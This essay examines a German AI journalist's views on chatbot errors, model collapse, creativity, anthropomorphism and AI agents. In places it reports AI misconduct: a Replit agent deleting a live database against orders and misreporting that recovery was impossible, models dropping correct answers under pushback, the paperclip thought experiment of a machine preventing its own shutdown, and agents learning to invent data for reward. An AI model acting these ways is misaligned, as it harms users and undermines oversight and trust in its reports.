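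The difficulty of the question matters as much. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) describes research, backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which accuracy on climate questions fell to 33.8 per cent for policy analysis. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that many answers were reliable and that no chatbot repeated the core falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some chatbots presented outdated rules as current, or gave the rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Someone asking about voter ID or asylum support could act on such an answer.

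### Model collapse

Chatbots' mistakes end up on the web, where developers collect training data. Kilg and Schmalzried discussed this problem on 20 August 2024 in "Erstickt die KI an ihren eigenen Daten?" ("Is AI choking on its own data?"). The notes in MyPodcastData describe it as one of the greatest threats to the internet and the AI world, and include the question of whether an AI that learns from itself falls ill and collapses or creates a new super-AI. The hosts first covered an AI search engine that had gone wrong, apparently Perplexity, and "KI-Bullshit 2.0", then model collapse.

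They linked to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* by Shumailov and colleagues (2024). The researchers further trained a small language model from Meta, with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. Then they had it write a new data set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. They measured quality by perplexity, which is e raised to the average penalty per token. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. The first model scored about 34 on real text. Later models trained without the original articles scored 20 to 28 points worse. By the ninth generation, one passage about church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

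When each new model is trained only on text written by the previous one, rare facts disappear first. Suppose that one text in 100 mentions an unusual fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 100 new texts. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. If none does, a model trained only on those texts cannot learn it. Over many generations, this happens to one rare fact after another, and each model's own errors add to the loss.

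The result depends on discarding the real data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random tenth of the original articles in each round, quality fell only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept all the real data and added each generation's output to it. They found that this prevented the decline that occurred when new output replaced the old data, both in language models trained on children's stories and in models for images and molecules.

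They also proved this for a simple statistical model. If developers replace the data each time, the error caused by random noise grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so after 100 rounds it is 100 times as large as after the first. If they accumulate the data, the batch from round *i* makes up 1/*i* of the total and adds 1/*i*² times the first round's error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.64 times its first value, however many rounds there are.

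Accumulation is closer to what happens on the web, where old pages mostly stay up when new ones appear, but it doesn't make artificial text harmless. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) showed that even a small fixed share of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), Kazdan and colleagues let the data accumulate but trained each model on only a fixed amount of it, as a limited budget would require. Quality declined gradually rather than collapsing.

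Developers also choose their training data. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model largely on synthetic text in 2024, with good results, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also uses text written by models. The podcast's notes link to both an article on synthetic data and the *Nature* paper, so listeners could find both sides. With hindsight, the collapse looks like a hazard of careless data collection, and the announcement's phrase "greatest threats" was too strong. A more immediate problem is that a chatbot with web access can repeat false claims from a page the day it appears, without any retraining.

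### Checking an answer

The August notes link to an earlier episode on hallucinations and "AI bullshit", "Wie schaffe ich, dass KI mir die Wahrheit sagt?" ("How do I get AI to tell me the truth?"). They don't name its hosts, so the advice in it may not be Kilg's. In the April 2023 interview, Kilg advises keeping to journalistic standards and points to guidelines from the German news agency dpa, which call for using AI only "under human supervision".

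The most obvious check is to open the source and look for the claim. This catches the error that the broadcasters found most often, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*. Seeing a trusted publisher's name in the answer is not enough. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video imitating the magazine. A source can also be unreliable even when the chatbot reports it accurately. Reporters Without Borders found chatbots serving content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

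Checking the source's date can also reveal outdated information. Copilot's answer to the BBC described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, but its source was an article from 2006. This check works for anything that changes, such as officeholders, laws and death tolls, provided the page is dated and a newer page exists.

Asking the same question again in a new chat can expose a guess, as it did when a chatbot gave three different birthdays for Kalai. Matching answers prove much less, because a model that has learned a common misconception, or finds the same bad web page each time, will repeat the error.

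Challenging a chatbot's answer ("Are you sure?") is easy but unreliable, because the chatbot may drop an answer that was correct. In the climate research that IBTimes UK describes, all 15 models eventually abandoned accurate answers when users pushed back. It is safer to ask what evidence would settle the question and then look for that evidence elsewhere.

That leaves an independent second source, which Kilg's journalistic standards require. This works best when somebody has already checked the claim. Abu-Fadel cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93 per cent of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76 per cent of those that none had. But a published correction doesn't always stop models from repeating a false claim. Full Fact (2026) received misinformation from several models both before and after it had written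 about the claims. And many small facts have no second source online. To check the village mayor's birthday, a listener would have to find the one article or ring the town hall.

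## Explaining what chatbots can and cannot do

Kilg works with chatbots every day despite their mistakes, and much of what she asks them for can't be factually wrong. In her interview with the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung, she describes giving a bot an idea and asking it to write a beginning, or giving it a draft and asking it to continue. The result is rarely finished work, but whether she finds it good or silly, it turns her thinking in another direction, much as talking to a colleague does.

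She also uses chatbots as a thesaurus. With a printed thesaurus she would need a word to look up, but she can ask a chatbot for five words that mean something like the English "shady" and sound more professional. It might suggest "unseriös", "fragwürdig" or "dubios". She doesn't need to check these against a second source, because she knows the words and can immediately reject a bad one.

Kilg gave Priller-Gebhardt a more practical list of uses in April 2023: transcribing interviews, turning bullet points into scripts, and getting past writer's block with a text that "only needs to be adapted", though factual texts need more work than that.

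Some experimental evidence supports using a chatbot as a sparring partner. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an experiment in which about 300 people wrote very short stories, some of them with plot ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, and the less creative writers benefited most. But those stories also resembled one another more. A writer working alone wouldn't notice this similarity, because it appears only when many people ask the same model.

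### The avocado chair

Kilg says that a few years earlier she would have insisted that bots could never be creative. She thought they were good at maths and could write primitive texts, but not a poem that moved her. The chatbots of 2023, however, wrote poems on request and often got long multiplications wrong.

Her example of what changed is the first image generator that could design a chair in the style of an avocado. She doesn't name it, but she almost certainly means DALL·E, which OpenAI presented in January 2021 with pictures of avocado armchairs. OpenAI compressed each training picture into a grid of 32 by 32 tokens, each with one of 8,192 possible values, and placed them after the caption. The model learned to continue a caption with picture tokens, much as a language model continues a sentence with words. For the published examples, it generated 512 pictures per caption and a second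 model selected the 32 that fitted the caption best, so the avocado chairs were better than a typical attempt.

Kilg argues that the training data contained many chairs and surely some avocados, and that the system combined the two into "spacey" green chairs with a brown cushion for the stone. She is willing to call the result creative because a creative person also combines existing concepts in a new way. The philosopher Margaret Boden called this "combinational" creativity. Boden distinguished it from exploring what an existing style allows and from changing the style's rules, as composers did when they gave up tonality. Kilg's definition leaves out changing the rules, which makes it easier to call a machine creative.

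Nina Heinrich, one of the interviewers, asks whether the creative moment was the human idea of combining a chair with an avocado. Kilg calls this a very important point and agrees that a person still has the idea for the picture. The objection is only partly right, because although someone at OpenAI chose the pairing, the caption didn't mention a cushion, and turning the avocado's stone into one is the part that makes people smile.

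Kilg also cautions that machines which surprise us don't necessarily design things at a human level. Her caution was fair in 2023, but machines have since matched very able people in some kinds of demanding intellectual work. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. Each worked in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Neither solved the sixth problem, a tiling puzzle that nearly all the contestants also failed to solve.

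The problems were new, so the systems couldn't recall the solutions from their training data. But mathematicians had devised the problems and knew that each had a solution. Heinrich's objection still applies, because somebody else had the idea, but it no longer follows that the machine did the easy part.

### "Reads" and "understands"

Kilg corrects herself after saying that the computer "reads" its training text, and later says that chatbots "quasi" read the question. She doesn't qualify "understand" in this way. She says the models understand human language so well that she can describe the word she is looking for, and "das Ding versteht halt, was ich meine" ("the thing just gets what I mean"). She also says that a machine can learn to understand quite well, from word choice or the use of capitals, which feelings lie behind a comment.

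Kilg's use of the word "concept" raises a similar problem. In her comparison with the child and the cat, she says machines grasp concepts much less well than people do, yet the avocado chair impresses her because a machine combined two concepts.

Most of the tension disappears if "understand" means responding suitably to a request, even when it is worded unusually. The thesaurus is good evidence for understanding in this sense. But people also use the word to mean knowing what language is about, and in the recorded clip the computer scientist Katharina Zweig gives a different answer for that sense. She says ChatGPT knows nothing in the sense that it has no connection to real objects. It doesn't know what death or love means to us, she says, but it does know the contexts in which we talk about them, and can therefore do a surprising amount. Philine Janus, the other interviewer, shortens this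 to say that such systems know nothing, leaving out Zweig's more interesting point about contexts. Kilg answers Janus's next question without addressing either version.

Bender and Koller (2020) gave the best-known argument for Zweig's position in *Climbing towards NLU*. They imagine two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and eventually takes the place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't work out useful advice because it has never seen a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller conclude that nobody can learn meaning from the form of language alone.

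Li and colleagues (2023) found evidence against part of this in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could still work out from the model's internal activity which pieces lay on which squares. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's next moves fitted the new position. So a model can learn to represent what its text describes. But a board with 64 squares is very different from death or love, and the experiment doesn't address Zweig's point about those.

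Kilg warns about the verb "reads", which is less likely to mislead a general audience than "understands". People have long said that a computer "reads" a file, and few of them think it experiences the text as a person would. "Understands" is harder to avoid, but listeners are more likely to take it to mean that the chatbot has a mind.

### Feelings, and the people who have them

After Heinrich admitted to worrying that she might offend a chatbot or that it might find her stupid, Kilg said she can't help wanting to thank the bot, even though "I know that nothing lives there, nothing feels there". Her explanation is that until recently everything that communicated like a person was a person, so people have to get used to the exceptions. Treating a machine as if it had human feelings, intentions or understanding is usually called anthropomorphism.

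She applies the same idea to literature. In her talk in Malmö (Kilg, 2023, *Collaborating with More-Than-Human Columnists*), she acknowledged how much poetry and emotion a generated text can contain, but said "that is still just humans feeling the human feelings". The organisers' summary also reports the lesson that "AI cannot write stories". That wording is the organisers' own and is blunter than what she says in her interview, where she no longer rules out that a generated poem could move her.

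Kilg has also helped make machines seem human. Amazon gave Alexa a personality because people who talk to a device soon want to thank it or provoke it, and Kilg's job was to reward them with a good reply. She gave Anic a name and spoke of its parents. She also co-founded the Turing Agency, which ILB describes as an artistic agency exploring the blurred boundaries between humans and machines. Despite her warning, she thinks the habit of treating machines as human does no harm as long as people are aware of it, though companies can exploit it.

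A case from the 1960s suggests that knowing what a chatbot is protects people less than Kilg hopes. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' sentences into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew what it was, but after a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room.

One of Kilg's two examples of the danger is falling in love with a bot that the company then switches off. Something similar had already happened when she spoke. In February 2023, the company behind Replika, an artificial companion app, removed erotic conversation, and many users described the change as losing a partner. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newer model. So many people missed GPT-4o's manner that OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days.

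Her other example is a "nutrition advice bot" in the United States that gave "toxic" tips to people with eating disorders. This matches the case of Tessa, a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association, although Tessa was meant to help prevent eating disorders, not to advise on nutrition. In late May 2023, the activist Sharon Maxwell, who had had an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had recommended losing one to two pounds a week and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day. A psychologist who tried it got similar advice, and the charity took Tessa offline. Kilg says the tips triggered people who were ill. The published examples came from people testing the bot, so they show that the advice was dangerous but not how many patients it harmed.

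Tessa's history also fits Kilg's contrast between Alexa and ChatGPT more closely than she says. Researchers designed Tessa with replies written in advance, like the old Alexa. The company that ran it later added generative AI. The charity, which said it had never approved the change, thought it was offering a bot with predictable replies.

Kilg adds that advice affects people differently when something seems to be speaking to them than when they read it. There is some tension between this and an idea she likes later in the interview, an AI tutor for children that would be part learning program and part imaginary friend. It would have endless time, help with homework one day and invent a story the next. She thinks machines couldn't replace a teacher's ability to hear the question that a child can't yet put into words, or a teacher's pride when the child succeeds, even if they could hear a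 child's voice and recognise emotions in it. She also thinks nobody would want them to. But children are the users least able to keep in mind that nobody is there. In November 2025, Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with them, after several families had sued over harm to teenagers.

It is harder to establish that "nothing feels there" than Kilg's "I know" suggests. Most researchers doubt that today's chatbots feel anything, but they have no agreed test. Asking the chatbot doesn't help because, as Kilg explains, human feedback trained ChatGPT to reply that it is only a chatbot with no opinion, and different feedback could have trained it to claim the opposite. Her practical advice still holds, since a friendly tone is not evidence of affection, whether or not chatbots can feel.

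### A machine without a goal

Kilg considers it "very, very important" for understanding AI that these systems have no ideas or motivations of their own. She says "eine Maschine hat kein Ziel am Anfang des Tages" ("a machine has no goal at the start of the day"). It doesn't wake up wanting to design an avocado chair, but does so because people give it the job.

Kilg is less settled on what to call a chatbot. She prefers "collaborator" to "assistant" because the bots feel like a counterpart to her, but adds that they are only programs. Later she concludes that all current AI systems are tools. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) treats "competitor", "collaborator" and "tool" as rival ways of seeing AI and defends "tool". Margaryan was replying to the historian Yuval Harari, who had called AI an agent because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Kilg can use two of these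 labels because "collaborator" describes how the work feels and "tool" describes what she thinks the system is.

Since 2023, developers have built more and more systems that they call agents. In an interview with Max Planck Forschung (2026), the magazine of Germany's Max Planck Society, the computer scientist Krishna Gummadi points out that an AI model is a neural network that isn't active by itself and has to be distinguished from the computing environment around it. In a typical agent, a program gives the model a task and a list of possible actions, such as opening a web page or filling in a form. The model produces text that names an action. The program performs the action and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there until its output marks the task as finished. The program can also start this loop on a timer, so a machine can have a goal at the start of the day,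 though usually one that a person wrote earlier.

Kilg therefore said in Malmö that agency still belongs to the people who use AI, and that humans are responsible for every step in one way or another. A Canadian tribunal reasoned similarly in a case against Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and made Air Canada pay. The notes to the May 2024 episode about the 3,000 protein bars, reproduced on MyPodcastData, link to a report on the case.

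"The people who use it" is too narrow a description of who was responsible in the Air Canada case, because the user was the customer. *Agents Without Agency*, a 2025 paper, draws on the history of AI research and on social science to dispute the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual. Applying that view here would mean looking at the whole arrangement, including the airline that put the bot on its website and the firm that supplied it.

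### Paperclips

A week after the protein bars, Kilg and Schmalzried hosted "AI Alignment: Könnte eine KI uns alle umbringen?" ("AI alignment: could an AI kill us all?"). They spent six to seven minutes on each of four topics: the "paperclip maximizer", the meaning of "alignment", the origins of the fear of a super-AI, and the question "Echte Gefahr oder Spinnerei?" ("Real danger or nonsense?"). The episode notes don't include either host's answer to that question. They link to sources on the history and culture of the fear, but to no technical papers on alignment. The sources are Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking's 2014 warning, an article critical of the movements behind the fear, and a programme about old stories of this kind.

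The philosopher Nick Bostrom devised the paperclip thought experiment in 2003. Someone tells an extremely capable machine to make as many paperclips as possible. It acquires metal and energy to make more of them, and it prevents people from switching it off because that would mean fewer paperclips. It eventually turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people, even though it isn't hostile to them. The person who gave the instruction presumably wanted only a reasonable number. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually intend.

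Kilg's sentence about the start of the day is not reassuring here, because Bostrom's machine has no goal of its own either, only the one a person gave it. The danger comes from the steps it takes to reach that goal. Critics reply that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would also understand what the instruction meant. Bostrom's defenders answer that a machine could understand what people meant without being built to act on it.

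A much smaller, real case of this gap occurred in July 2025. The software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit and had told it to change nothing without his permission. According to his posts on X, it still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

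Kilg's description claims that the machine has no motive of its own and that it carries out the job people give it. The deleted database is consistent with the first claim, since nothing in Lemkin's account requires the agent to have had a wish of its own. It counts against the second claim if "carries out" means doing only what somebody asked for. In Kilg's defense, a person still set the task, and the responsibility lies with people, as she would presumably say.

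One plausible reason agents overstep their instructions is how they are trained. Suppose an agent has to submit a form that requires a telephone number, and nobody has given it one. If developers reward only successful submissions, the agent earns the full reward for making up a number and nothing for stopping to ask. It can therefore learn to make up numbers without any desire to deceive the website. People about to give an agent access to their email would benefit from knowing that it may take steps they never asked for.

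### Her later statements

Kilg's more recent public statements are mostly about organisations. According to Speakerinnen's summary of "The Librarians Reckoning", a talk she gave as Deutsche Welle's head of AI, she thinks AI can help journalists with research and managing information, but media companies will still have to verify facts and curate content. Her view has shifted slightly since April 2023, when she told Priller-Gebhardt that journalism would survive because society needs people who take the time to summarise complex matters, even though she had listed summarising among generative AI's abilities a few answers earlier. Verification is a safer task to reserve for people, because chatbots often cite sources that don't support their claims.

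The announcement of her talk at Tech Show Frankfurt in May 2026 focuses less on what the technology can do and more on why companies fail to adopt AI. She attributes this to trust, habits and infrastructure, including whether employees believe that AI will help or replace them. That fits the view of AI as a tool, but it doesn't show whether agents have changed what she would say about goals.

On her Substack page, Kilg recommends *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI will transform society gradually, like electricity, because people and institutions take decades to adapt, and that people can keep control of it. In her Frankfurt talk, Kilg also emphasizes slow adoption. But recommending the newsletter doesn't mean she agrees with every argument in it, and she may have recommended it before it took up this thesis,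 since it was called *AI Snake Oil* until 2025.
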